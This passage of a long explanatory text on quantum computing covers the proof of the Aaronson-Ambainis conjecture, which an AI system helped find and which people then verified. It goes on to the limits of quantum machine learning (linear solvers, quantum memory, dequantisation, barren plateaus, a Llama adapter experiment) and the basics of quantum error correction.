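where d is the degree and c is a fixed constant, about 0.0025 for polynomials with values between 0 and 1. For the four-bit example the bound is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸, far below the true value of 0.25. Its strength is that the number of variables doesn't appear in it. The same guarantee would hold if the polynomial had a trillion variables.

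The theorem fails without the condition on the degree. In a majority vote among a million people, one vote changes the outcome in fewer than one case in a thousand, and with more voters its influence shrinks towards zero while the variance stays the same. Majority vote is consistent with the theorem only because its polynomial has a very high degree, which also means that a quantum algorithm needs many queries to compute it.

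Earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially with the degree d. With ten quantum queries, d can be 20, which makes d⁶ 64 million. One of the older bounds that Turturean cites divides by d⁴e^(4d) instead, which is about 10^40 at that degree.

### From an influential bit to a classical imitation

A classical computer can imitate the quantum algorithm by using the variables' influence to choose which bit to read next. It works out the polynomial p from the algorithm's description, queries the bit with the largest influence and substitutes the answer into p. The new polynomial has one variable fewer and no higher degree, so the theorem applies again. The computer repeats this until the variance is small, then outputs the mean of the remaining polynomial.

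In the four-bit example, one query, to x₄, is nearly enough. If x₄ is 0, the remaining polynomial has a mean of 0.2 and never exceeds 0.4. If x₄ is 1, it has a mean of 0.7 and stays between 0.6 and 0.9. In both cases, the mean is off by at most 0.2 as a guess, whatever the other three bits are.

The procedure has to stop because the total influence of the bits starts at no more than 2T, and each query lowers the expected total by the influence of the bit it reads. In the example, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.05. While the variance is not yet small, the theorem guarantees that the next query will lower the expected total by at least a certain amount, so the procedure can't continue for long.

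Turturean calculates that the imitation needs at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ queries to come within ε of the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes, on all but a fraction δ of inputs. This is a fixed power of T, so the quantum algorithm's saving in queries is not exponential. The bound is still too large to be practical. For ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both at 0.1, it is about 6.6 × 10^34 classical queries. A classical computer could read the whole of any input shorter than that, so the bound is informative only for very long inputs, such as a black box that returns one bit for each of the 2^200 strings of 200 bits.

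### What the certificates do

A certificate for an input is a set of its bits whose values are enough to determine the answer. If the question is whether two bits are both 1, a single 0 is a certificate for "no", but a certificate for "yes" needs both bits. Certificates for opposite answers must disagree on some bit, because otherwise one input could contain both. If all the certificates are small, these disagreements have to fall on relatively few bits, which suggests that some bit has a lot of influence on the answer.

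The proof needs a version of the certificate for polynomials, where the answer is a number. A fractional certificate gives each bit of the present input a nonnegative weight. For every other input, the weights on the bits where the two inputs differ must add up to at least the difference in p. In the four-bit example, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 meet this condition at the input 0000, for a total weight of 0.8.

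Agarwal and Ben-David showed that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has, at every input, a fractional certificate of size at most a constant times d². According to Blanc and colleagues, the proof uses the low degree only here. The rest of the proof shows that if the certificates are small, some bit must be influential.

For yes-or-no functions, the key inequality says that the largest influence is at least 4 times the product of two averages. Both average the reciprocal of the certificate size over all inputs, but the first counts "no" inputs as zero and the second counts "yes" inputs as zero. In the question about two bits, a quarter of the inputs are "yes" with certificates of size 2, and three quarters are "no" with certificates of size 1, so the bound is 4 × (1/4 × 1/2) × (3/4 × 1) = 3/8. Each bit changes the answer half the time, so the largest influence is 1/2, slightly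 above the bound.

The proof in Turturean's paper starts with pairs of opposite inputs, which differ in every bit, where one gives "yes" and the other "no". For these pairs, it uses the determinant of a matrix that has a row and a column for every "yes" input, extending an idea from David Reimer's work on probability. For any other pair of a "yes" and a "no" input, fixing the bits on which they agree leaves a smaller problem in which they are opposite, so applying the argument to every such problem covers all pairs.

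The last part goes back from yes-or-no functions to polynomials by asking whether p exceeds some threshold. Dividing the certificates for p by the distance between p and the threshold gives certificates for this question, but they become very large for inputs where p is close to the threshold. An inequality based on the largest certificate essentially follows from older results, but Blanc and colleagues point out that it would fail here for this reason. An inequality based on averages still works, since the inputs near the threshold contribute little. Turturean's version combines all thresholds instead of picking one. The certificate size and the limit on how much p can change in total when each bit flips in turn are both of order d². The first enters the final bound twice and the second once, which gives d⁶.

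### How an AI system found the proof

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), the startup where David Turturean works, announced the proof on 6 November 2026. Turturean chose the problem and built a system in which many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model worked together. Some searched the literature for ideas, others proposed and tested new ones, and some supervised the rest. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which relays a TechCrunch report, names the model as Fable 5.2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed and how much the model did.

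The instances had a complete proof on the third day of the run. Its bound was much weaker than the final one, with an influence of at least (Var(p)/d)²² in the simplified form that Aaronson and Ambainis had used. When asked to improve the bound, the system lowered the exponent to 11 and then to 7. A model also wrote the first draft of the paper. Turturean reviewed and edited the draft, and he takes responsibility for the paper's correctness.

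Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had announced a proof in 2019 and later withdrawn it, so an error in the new proof was a real possibility. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted the new proof's main theorem and its translation into the original conjecture. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) describes the limits of this check, based on the documentation that PSI published with the code. A human still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the same as the conjecture. Lean didn't check the written paper, and one of the four final theorems relies on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalised.

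People have since checked much of this. Guy Blanc of MIT and three colleagues at Stanford studied the proof and published their exposition on 10 November. In August they had proved the limit for quantum algorithms that make their queries in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Their exposition accepts worse exponents, Var(p)⁸/d¹² instead of Var(p)^(5/2)/d⁶, to shorten the argument, and explains how each step relates to earlier work. They report that they used Anthropic's public models and received no money from Anthropic or PSI.

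On the same day, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, derived the conjecture by a different route. They had tried for four months with ChatGPT's help but lacked one ingredient, which Turturean's certificate inequality supplied. They use a special case of the inequality, which they prove again from scratch. Their paper also gives a much better classical imitation of quantum algorithms that compute a definite yes or no on a sizeable share δ of inputs. If the classical algorithm may err on a fraction ε of that share, it can imitate T quantum queries with a constant times T⁶/(εδ)² queries. For ten quantum queries, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 1, this is 100 million times the constant.

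No journal had reviewed the proof when Infobae wrote about it on 7 November. Aaronson wrote a day later that he did not yet understand it himself but believed it because of the Lean check and because other experts had gone through it. The second derivation makes an error in the central inequality even less likely. If the theorem is wrong, a formal check and two groups of specialists have all missed the same mistake.

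### What the theorem leaves open

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead." Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, because a periodic input is one of the rare exceptions. It also doesn't affect simulations of physics and chemistry, which generally don't depend on black-box queries.

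The theorem also counts queries, not running time, as Swayne (2026) stresses in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The classical imitation must find the most influential of perhaps 2^200 variables, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that calculation takes. The theorem does have an indirect consequence for running time, through earlier work by Blanc and colleagues. If classical computers could solve in polynomial time everything that quantum computers can, then giving both machines a random black box would not restore the quantum advantage on most inputs. Proving that the random box does give such an advantage would therefore also settle a major open question about computation without the box.

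The restriction to yes-or-no questions matters too, because Yamakawa and Zhandry found an exponential speedup for a search problem in 2022. Their problem starts from an error-correcting code, a set of long strings that obey certain algebraic rules. A random black box accepts or rejects each possible symbol at each position, and the task is to find a string in the code whose symbols are all accepted. Asking only whether such a string exists would remove the difficulty, because the answer is almost always yes.

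Like decoded quantum interferometry, the method uses a Fourier transform to turn the search into a decoding problem. The code is structured even though the black box is random. Structure in what one is looking for can therefore be enough for an exponential speedup, even if the data has none.

### Inputs that are not random

People and machines rarely reason about random strings. Photographs, sentences and medical records make up a tiny fraction of all the bit strings of their length, so they could all be among the theorem's exceptions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out quantum computers being exponentially better at reasoning about them.

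Unusual inputs don't necessarily allow an exponential quantum speedup. In *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026) considered inputs in which each bit is independently 1 with some fixed probability, such as 90%, and inputs with a fixed proportion of 1s. They proved that the conjecture holds for these inputs if it holds for uniformly random bits, so Turturean's theorem now covers them too. A typical string with 90% 1s is extremely unlikely to come from fair coin flips, but that doesn't give a quantum computer an exponential advantage.

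Real data has much richer regularities than a surplus of 1s, and classical machine learning depends on them. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. A picture of a cat still shows a cat if the animal moves to the left or a chair hides its tail. These regularities let a program infer a lot about the whole from a small sample, so a classical computer needs less computation to do the task. As with the heuristics for search, a quantum computer then has less computation to save.

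Suppose a black-box function has a hidden period, with values that look random within each period and then repeat exactly. Knowing the value at one point doesn't help predict the next, and a classical program gets no information about the period until it happens to find the same value twice. With random sampling, the number of queries this takes is about the square root of the period, or around 10^300 for a period of 600 digits. Shor's algorithm works because the values repeat exactly over enormous distances, even though no pattern is visible locally.

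A large quantum advantage needs a pattern that interference can detect and classical sampling misses. Factoring and the polynomial problem of Jordan and colleagues seem to have such patterns, and both come from exact algebra. A Fourier transform can also pick out the pattern in a photograph, but that pattern is mostly gradual changes in brightness, which a classical program can find by averaging neighbouring pixels. A mind working on number theory or the behaviour of strongly entangled materials would have good use for a quantum computer. Nobody has identified such a pattern in planning a journey or understanding a paragraph, though no theorem rules one out.

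## Machine learning on quantum computers

Most machine learning is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A photograph becomes a list of pixel values, and training adjusts another list, the parameters, until the model's predictions fit the examples. The 2^n amplitudes of n qubits also form a list, and a single gate can change all of them at once. Researchers have tried to use this in two main ways. One is to encode the data in the amplitudes and do linear algebra on them. The other is to build a circuit with adjustable gates and train it like a neural network.

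### Solving equations with amplitudes

*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) introduced the algorithm that most of the linear-algebra work builds on. The problem is to find the list x that satisfies Ax = b, given an N-by-N matrix A and a list b of N numbers. Fitting a linear model to data means solving a system of this kind.

A symmetric matrix has special directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a vector. The factor is the eigenvalue. To solve Ax = b, one can split b into parts along these directions and divide each part by its eigenvalue. The quantum algorithm does this in four steps:

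1. It loads b into the amplitudes of about log₂N qubits.
2. It makes these qubits evolve as if A were the physical law that governed them, for a superposition of different times. The phase of each part of b then turns at a rate set by its eigenvalue. A Fourier transform writes that rate into a second register, much as it finds the period in Shor's algorithm.
3. It rotates one extra qubit so that the amplitude of its 1 state is proportional to 1 divided by the eigenvalue.
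4. It undoes step 2 and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits have amplitudes proportional to x. If the result is 0, the attempt has failed.

As an example, let the rows of A be (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), and let b be (1, 0). A has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and 1/2 along (1, −1), and b is half the sum of these two vectors. Dividing each part of b by its eigenvalue doubles the second part, which gives x = (3/2, −1/2). The algorithm outputs a qubit with amplitudes 3/√10 and −1/√10. Measuring it gives 0 with probability 9/10 and doesn't reveal the minus sign.

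The running time is roughly log(N) × s²κ²/ε, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row, ε is the permitted error, and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A good classical method, conjugate gradients, takes about N × s√κ × log(1/ε). For a trillion equations with s = κ = 10 and an error of 1%, ignoring constants, the quantum algorithm takes about 40 million steps and conjugate gradients about 150 trillion. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) later replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε).

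Harrow and colleagues also showed how to turn any quantum circuit into a system of equations that their algorithm can solve. A classical algorithm that solved all such systems as quickly could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which few researchers think is possible. But these systems are artificial, and the equations in a machine-learning problem may not be as hard.

### Four conditions

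Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, published in Nature Physics as *Read the fine print* (2015), lists four conditions that an application must meet to keep the exponential speedup.

- The computer has to load b quickly. If that takes N steps, the gain is gone before the algorithm starts. The entries of b also have to be fairly even in size, unless the memory holds extra information about where the large ones are. A list with a single 1 hidden among zeros would otherwise give an exponentially fast unstructured search, which Bennett and colleagues ruled out.
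- The computer has to apply the evolution in step 2 quickly. Known methods manage this when A is sparse, meaning that each row has few nonzero entries, and for some other special matrices.
- The condition number has to be small. If it grows like a power of N, so does the running time.
- The user has to be content with a small part of the answer. A measurement can show where x has very large entries, or estimate how well x matches some fixed list, but finding any particular entry generally takes about N runs.

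At the time, Aaronson knew of one application that anyone had worked out from start to finish, a calculation by Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse of how objects scatter radio waves. They could compute the equations from a formula for the object's shape, so there was no large dataset to load. But they couldn't rule out a fast classical method for the same restricted task.

Lloyd, Garnerone and Zanardi proposed another method, which counts holes in a cloud of data points. A hundred points have only 4,950 distances between them but 2^100 possible groups, which the quantum computer generates itself. The method works well only if a large share of the possible groups occur in the data.

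Photographs and medical records don't come from a short formula. For them, everything depends on the loading.

### Quantum memory

The usual answer is quantum random-access memory, or QRAM. Ordinary memory takes one address and returns the number stored there, while QRAM takes a superposition of addresses and returns a superposition in which each address is paired with its number. The numbers can be stored as ordinary bits.

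*Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates* (2026) describes the best-known QRAM design, the bucket brigade of Giovannetti and colleagues. It is a binary tree of quantum switches with the memory cells at the bottom. The first qubit of the address sets the top switch to left or right, the next sets a switch one level down, and so on. A final qubit follows the open path to the cell and picks up the data. If the address is in a superposition, so is the path. A memory with N cells needs N − 1 switches, so a billion cells need about a billion switches, although a query passes through only 30 levels.

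The resources a memory needs depend on whether outside equipment has to control its switches during every query. Jaques (2023), in *QRAM*, calls memories that need this control active, and those that run by themselves once a query begins passive. The control equipment for an active memory with a billion switches is itself a huge parallel computer, which in many applications could run a classical algorithm and finish just as fast. Aaronson similarly points out that a classical machine with a separate processor for each stored number could solve a system of linear equations in about (log N)² steps.

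Jaques concludes that quantum computers lose most of their asymptotic advantage in linear algebra if their memory is active, and that existing proposals are unlikely to yield large-scale passive memory that needs few resources to run. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) is more open to a compromise, a memory that is technically active but needs so few resources to run that it behaves like a passive one at useful sizes. Nobody has built such a memory at the scale of a large dataset.

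### Tang's algorithm

Even a quantum memory with no overhead doesn't guarantee an exponential speedup. Suppose a shop has m customers, n products, and a table of how much each customer likes each product. Most of the table is unknown, but if customers have only a few kinds of taste, a small number k of patterns nearly determines the rest. In 2016, Kerenidis and Prakash presented a quantum algorithm that recommends a product in time proportional to log(mn) times a power of k, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024). The classical methods known then needed time that grew as a power of m and n, so the algorithm looked like an exponential gain on a commercially useful task.

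Ewin Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018) removed the exponential speedup that a 2016 quantum algorithm had over known classical algorithms for the same task. The quantum algorithm needs the data stored in a particular tree structure, and Tang saw that a classical program could use the same structure.

Suppose a customer rates four products 3, 4, 0 and 12. The tree stores the squares of these ratings, 9, 16, 0 and 144, then the sums of neighbouring pairs, 25 and 144, and the total, 169. A classical program starts at the total and goes left with probability 25/169 or right with probability 144/169, then chooses in the same way at the next level. It reaches each product with probability proportional to the square of its rating, just as measuring a quantum state with these ratings as amplitudes would. With n products, the walk takes about log₂n steps.

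These samples are enough for a lot of linear algebra. To estimate the inner product of two lists u and v (the sum of the products u_i × v_i), the program samples positions i from u, computes v_i/u_i each time, and multiplies the average by the sum of the squares of u's entries. The number of samples depends on the desired accuracy but not on the length of the lists. Tang's algorithm samples rows and columns of the table in a similar way to find the few patterns that matter.

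Aaronson's 2015 essay contained an early case of this. A 2013 quantum algorithm for sorting data into two clusters took about log(mn)/ε steps, but Aaronson found that classical sampling takes about log(mn)/ε² under the conditions needed to load the data. After Tang's result, researchers found classical versions of many other quantum learning algorithms, a process they call dequantisation. *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (Tang, 2019) describes a weakness shared by most of these quantum algorithms. Preparing the input can take so long that the quantum algorithm ends up as slow as a classical one.

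### What dequantisation leaves

The sampling methods work well when a few patterns dominate the matrix. A number called ρ measures this. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, divided by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the matrix stretches r directions equally and sends all the others to zero, ρ is √r.

For a fixed condition number and accuracy, quantum algorithms need about ρ queries to the memory, and the best classical sampling algorithms need about ρ⁴. With 100 equally important directions, ρ is 10, so a quantum algorithm needs roughly 10 queries and a classical one roughly 10,000. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that the classical number can't be reduced much further in the worst case. On the hard matrices used in the proof, a classical algorithm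 can do little better than read the entire matrix. Neither count includes the work of loading the memory. The researchers credit the main result to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and report that they checked the proofs themselves.

An exponential gap can remain when the matrix is sparse but has no small set of dominant patterns. If a matrix with N rows stretches all N directions by similar amounts, ρ is about √N, so the running time of the sampling methods grows as a power of N, while the quantum algorithm's grows as a power of log N. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a proof by Grønlund and Larsen of an exponential separation for sparse systems of this general type. Tables of customers' tastes are different, because product recommendation is based on the assumption that a few patterns explain most of the table.

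### Large data, small memory

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to do without quantum memory. The method, quantum oracle sketching, processes data one sample at a time and throws each sample away after use.

Suppose an algorithm needs a query that multiplies the amplitude of address x by −1 whenever f(x) is 1. There are 1,000 addresses, and the computer receives a million random samples, each consisting of an address x and its value f(x). For every sample with f(x) = 1, it turns the phase of address x by a thousandth of a half-turn. Each address comes up about 1,000 times, so where f(x) = 1 the turns add up to roughly a half-turn, which multiplies the amplitude by −1. The computer never stores the table of values, but it needs many samples. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) notes that each query uses its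 own batch of samples, and that the batches must get larger as the number of queries grows, to keep the total error down. For N addresses, Q queries and a total error of ε, the method needs on the order of NQ²/ε samples. With a million addresses, 100 queries and an error of 0.1, that is about 10^11.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log N can use this to classify data, find the main pattern in a dataset and estimate properties of the solution of a linear system. A classical machine with memory below about N^0.99 can't do the same from a comparable number of samples. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, the number of samples a classical machine that small needs grows faster than any fixed power of N. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

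However, the exponential advantage is in memory rather than speed. A classical computer with enough memory to hold the dataset takes a comparable time, and Zhao and colleagues say that it may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. Their proofs of the lower bounds also use specially constructed datasets. As evidence that ordinary data behave similarly, they compared methods on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits could replace a classical memory 10,000 to a million times larger. They predicted the quantum results from the algorithm's mathematical guarantees, without running it on a quantum computer. The classical methods were general-purpose rather than tailored to the datasets, and the film reviews fit easily into a laptop's memory.

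In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) explains that the method requires qubits to stay coherent while the whole data stream arrives and hardware to accept new data during a computation. Markidis also tested the method on matching related DNA sequences, using circuits prepared in advance. This version needed relatively few samples, but its circuits were still too deep for current devices, and preparing them in advance removes the method's guarantee about memory.

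### Training a quantum circuit

The other design needs fewer qubits and shorter circuits, so researchers could try it on existing hardware. It treats a quantum circuit as a model with adjustable parameters. A common version works like this:

1. The computer encodes an example, such as a few measurements of a patient, as the angles of some gates.
2. It applies further gates whose angles are the model's parameters, alternating with fixed gates that entangle the qubits.
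3. It measures the qubits. Many repetitions give an average, which serves as the prediction.
4. A classical computer compares the prediction with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The loop then starts again.

Step 4 needs the slope of the error with respect to each parameter. For a typical gate, two extra circuits are enough, one with the angle a quarter-turn larger and one with the angle a quarter-turn smaller. Half the difference between their average measurement results is the slope of the average result. If a gate rotates a qubit from 0 by 30 degrees, the chance of measuring 1 is 75% at 120 degrees and 25% at −60 degrees, so the slope is 0.25.

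Backpropagation calculates all the slopes of an ordinary neural network together, using only as much computation as a few runs of the network. Calculating the slopes for the quantum circuit requires two circuits per parameter, each run many times. With a million parameters, one small adjustment would need two million circuits.

### Barren plateaus

A more serious problem is that the slopes can be too small to measure. Suppose a circuit rotates each of 50 qubits by its own angle, and training should make all 50 come out as 0. The score is the fraction of runs in which they all do. With random starting angles, each qubit has on average a 1/2 chance of coming out as 0, so the average score is 1/2^50, or about 10^−15. A million runs will almost certainly not produce all 0s even once. Changing one angle doesn't help, because the other 49 qubits are still wrong. Every measured slope is therefore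 zero, which gives no indication of how to change the angles.

McClean and colleagues showed in *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (2018) that the problem is far more general. In a deep circuit with random parameters, the state spreads over all 2^n amplitudes, and changing one parameter hardly affects a fixed measurement. The typical slope shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, and measuring it takes exponentially many runs. Other researchers found that hardware noise can also flatten the landscape.

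The problem is easy to fix in the 50-qubit example by making the score the average fraction of qubits that come out as 0. Each angle then contributes separately, and the slope for each angle can be as large as 1/100, which a quantum computer can measure. But a classical computer can then treat each qubit by itself and doesn't need the quantum circuit.

Cerezo and colleagues (2023) argued in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that this trade-off is common. They examined the kinds of circuit that provably avoid barren plateaus, such as shallow circuits with local measurements and circuits with strong symmetries. In most cases, the part of the computation that affects the result stays within a region of the state space whose size grows only as a power of the number of qubits. A classical computer can therefore simulate that part and run the training loop,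 though it may first need some measurements from a quantum computer.

This argument rests on known cases, not a theorem about all circuits, and Cerezo and colleagues discuss exceptions. A well-chosen starting point might lie in a steep region even if most of the landscape is flat. Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2024) replied with recipes for trainable circuits that, under standard assumptions, no efficient classical method can replace, though they didn't claim these circuits were useful. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025), by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues, describes trainable circuits without barren plateaus that learn to produce distributions a classical computer can't sample from, and reports tests on a 68-qubit processor. The trade-off therefore isn't universal, but the known exceptions use carefully designed circuits and data, and none shows an advantage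 on language or images.

### Quantum models on ordinary data

In *Better than classical? The subtle art of benchmarking quantum machine learning models*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) tested 12 popular quantum models from the literature on ordinary small problems. They trained the models in classical simulation, without noise, on 160 datasets made from six kinds of yes-or-no classification task by varying the size or difficulty. They compared the results with those of standard classical models that had little specialised design, such as a simple neural network.

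Overall, the classical models did better. The researchers also removed the entangling gates from some of the quantum models, which makes a circuit easy to simulate, and those models often did as well as before or better. So entanglement wasn't responsible for the accuracy of these models on these tasks.

The simulations could cover only small circuits, so a quantum advantage might still appear at larger sizes. Neural networks also disappointed people for decades before they became large enough to be useful. But they improved when researchers had more data and faster hardware, whereas larger quantum circuits have the additional problem that the slopes used to train them become flatter.

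### Data that suit a quantum learner

Some learning tasks have a proven quantum advantage. *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (Liu, Arunachalam and Temme, 2021) constructs such a task from the discrete logarithm problem, which is closely related to factoring.

A small version uses the numbers 1 to 10, which are the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 11. Starting from exponent 0, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. The first five get the label "yes" and the other five "no". From 1 to 10, the labels are then yes, yes, no, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no, which looks like noise. Anyone who can find the exponents can sort the numbers by them, and each label then forms a single block.

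With numbers hundreds of digits long, no efficient classical learner can do noticeably better than guessing, unless discrete logarithms are easy to compute classically. The quantum learner turns each number into a superposition of numbers whose exponents form a long consecutive run. Numbers with nearby exponents have overlapping runs, and the quantum computer can measure the overlap. A standard classical method then uses these overlaps to find the boundary, and it tolerates errors in measuring them. The pattern comes from number theory, as in Shor's algorithm.

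The advantage is more natural when the object of study is itself quantum, as *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang et al., 2022) demonstrated. Scientists normally measure an unknown quantum state one copy at a time, and each measurement destroys information about the properties it didn't target. If a quantum memory stores two copies, a joint measurement can give information about properties that can't be measured precisely together on a single copy. For some tasks, the number of copies needed then grows in proportion to the number of qubits instead of exponentially.

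The researchers tested this with up to 40 qubits of a Google superconducting processor, and the advantage persisted despite the noise. Such a quantum learner could be much better at discovering the properties of new materials or molecules, but it has to receive the quantum states themselves, for example from a sensor connected to the computer. The advantage is lost once somebody has measured the states one by one and recorded the results.

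### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives rewards and repeats what worked. *Experimental quantum speed-up in reinforcement learning agents* (Saggio et al., 2021) describes a quantum version built with single photons on an optical chip. One part of the chip served as the agent and another as its environment.

At the start, the agent had a 1% chance of choosing a rewarded sequence of actions. In the quantum mode, it sent the environment a photon in a superposition of sequences, and the environment flipped the sign of the rewarded ones. Grover's algorithm uses this kind of query, and one round raises the chance from 1% to nearly 9%. The agent then had to play the resulting sequence in the ordinary way to find out whether it earned a reward. When it earned one, the agent adjusted its future choices.

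Each quantum attempt therefore takes two interactions with the environment. The extra interaction is worthwhile only while amplification greatly raises the chance of success, for example from 1% to 9%. Once the agent's ordinary chance of success reaches about 40%, two ordinary attempts do better than one amplified attempt, so the agent switched to the classical mode. Over the whole task, the average learning time fell from about 270 attempts to about 100.

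The agent needs an environment that responds to a superposition of actions and keeps no record of which action it received. A road or a patient doesn't meet these conditions, because decoherence would destroy the superposition almost at once. An environment simulated on the quantum computer itself can meet them, so an agent could use the method to plan inside its own model of the world. It would get the quadratic speedup of Grover's algorithm, with the same limits.

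### The Llama experiment

In 2026, news outlets reported that a quantum computer had improved a widely used language model. The reports were based on *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. The researchers added a small component, called an adapter, to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and ran the adapter on a 156-qubit IBM processor.

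At one point in its seventh attention layer, Llama represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of 4,096 numbers. The adapter divides this list into 1,024 groups of four and multiplies each group by its own 4 × 4 matrix, which rotates the four numbers without changing their overall size. Each rotation has six parameters, for a total of 6,144. Four numbers fit into the amplitudes of two qubits, so a two-qubit circuit can perform each rotation. Measurement reveals only the sizes of the resulting amplitudes, so the method copies the signs from the input numbers.

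The researchers trained the adapter entirely on classical computers and left Llama's own parameters unchanged. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, fell from 8.877 to 8.752 on Wikipedia text, an improvement of 1.4%. They also calculated perplexity classically, because measuring it on the quantum processor would have cost too much. When they simulated the processor's noise, perplexity was 8.759.

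The adapter could have run on a classical computer, and it did for the main result. Its rotations take about 16,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the rest of the model. The IBM processor took just over three minutes to do the same work for one token, and about four hours and 24 minutes for a full text. Aizpurua and colleagues say that the circuits are classically simulable and that the run shows feasibility on hardware, not a computational advantage. An unrestricted classical matrix in the same place improved perplexity by 3.3% but needed 2,730 times as many parameters.

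The preprint highlights two exam questions, one on which planets have rings and one on gene flow, that the original model got wrong and the version with the adapter got right. When the researchers asked the planet question repeatedly, the original model was right 25% to 35% of the time, and the version with the adapter was right 60% to 90% of the time. The original model could therefore sometimes answer that question, although the Bosnian news site Mondo called both questions unsolvable for it. Both came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Accuracy on the whole set differed by only 0.2 percentage points with and without the adapter, so losses on some questions must have nearly cancelled out the gains on others.

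Aizpurua and colleagues expect larger circuits to bring the benefit. A 10-qubit circuit with about 2,000 adjustable gates acts on 1,024 amplitudes, and describing an arbitrary rotation of that many numbers takes about 524,000 parameters. But the circuit can reach only a tiny fraction of those rotations, and a classical program could store the same 2,000 parameters and calculate their effect. In a simulation with the current processor's noise, three-qubit blocks already raised a smaller model's perplexity from 34 to 1,189, and with four-qubit blocks the output was random words. Better hardware would reduce the noise, but the computer would still have to load a new list of numbers for every token and then read the whole list out. Aaronson's first and fourth conditions apply to these two steps.

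## What error correction and slow gates do to a speedup

The speedups described so far assume gates that never fail. Quantinuum (2025) called its 98-qubit Helios the most accurate commercial quantum computer in the world, and reported an error rate of 0.079% for its two-qubit gates, or about one failure in 1,270. Cryptography, chemistry and optimisation need between a billion and a trillion operations, according to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026). A computation that long is possible only if the machine corrects errors as it runs. Error correction takes so many qubits and so much time that it can cancel out a quadratic speedup.

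### Finding an error without reading the data

A classical memory can protect a bit by storing it three times and taking a majority vote. A quantum computer can't copy an unknown state, and measuring a qubit to see whether it has changed destroys its superposition. Quantum error correction avoids both problems by spreading one qubit's state over several entangled qubits and measuring only how those qubits compare.

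The simplest example protects a qubit with amplitudes (a, b) by encoding it in three physical qubits, with amplitude a on 000 and b on 111. If the middle qubit flips by mistake, the amplitudes move to 010 and 101. The computer checks whether the first two qubits match and whether the last two match. Both checks fail for 010 and for 101, so the results identify the middle qubit without revealing anything about a or b. The superposition survives, and flipping the middle qubit again restores the original state.

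Each check needs a helper qubit that starts at 0. Two controlled-NOT gates, one from each of the two data qubits, flip the helper once if the data qubits differ. If the data qubits match, the gates flip it twice or not at all. The computer then measures only the helper. A classical program called the decoder uses the list of check results, called the syndrome, to work out the most likely errors. It can be wrong when more than one qubit flips. If the first and third qubits both flip, the syndrome is the same as for a flip of the middle one, so the attempted repair flips the middle one too and leaves a on 111 and b on 000.

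Errors can also change the sign of an amplitude, which ruins interference, so practical codes have a second set of checks for signs. The Steane code, which uses seven physical qubits, can correct any error on any one of them, including small inaccuracies. If a gate rotates a qubit slightly too far, the result is the correct state plus a small amplitude of a flipped one. Measuring the syndrome leaves either the correct state or a complete flip, which the decoder can correct.

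### The threshold

The checks need gates, which can also fail. A larger code can survive more errors, but it also has more places for errors to occur, so it helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains that above this threshold, encoding adds more errors than it corrects.

The best-studied code for flat chips is the surface code. It arranges d² data qubits in a square and uses d² − 1 more for the checks, so a logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. The number d is the code distance. Misleading the decoder takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors, which gives the approximate rule

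logical error rate ≈ C × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and C is a constant. The simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between about 0.5% and 1.1% per gate, depending on the assumptions about noise.

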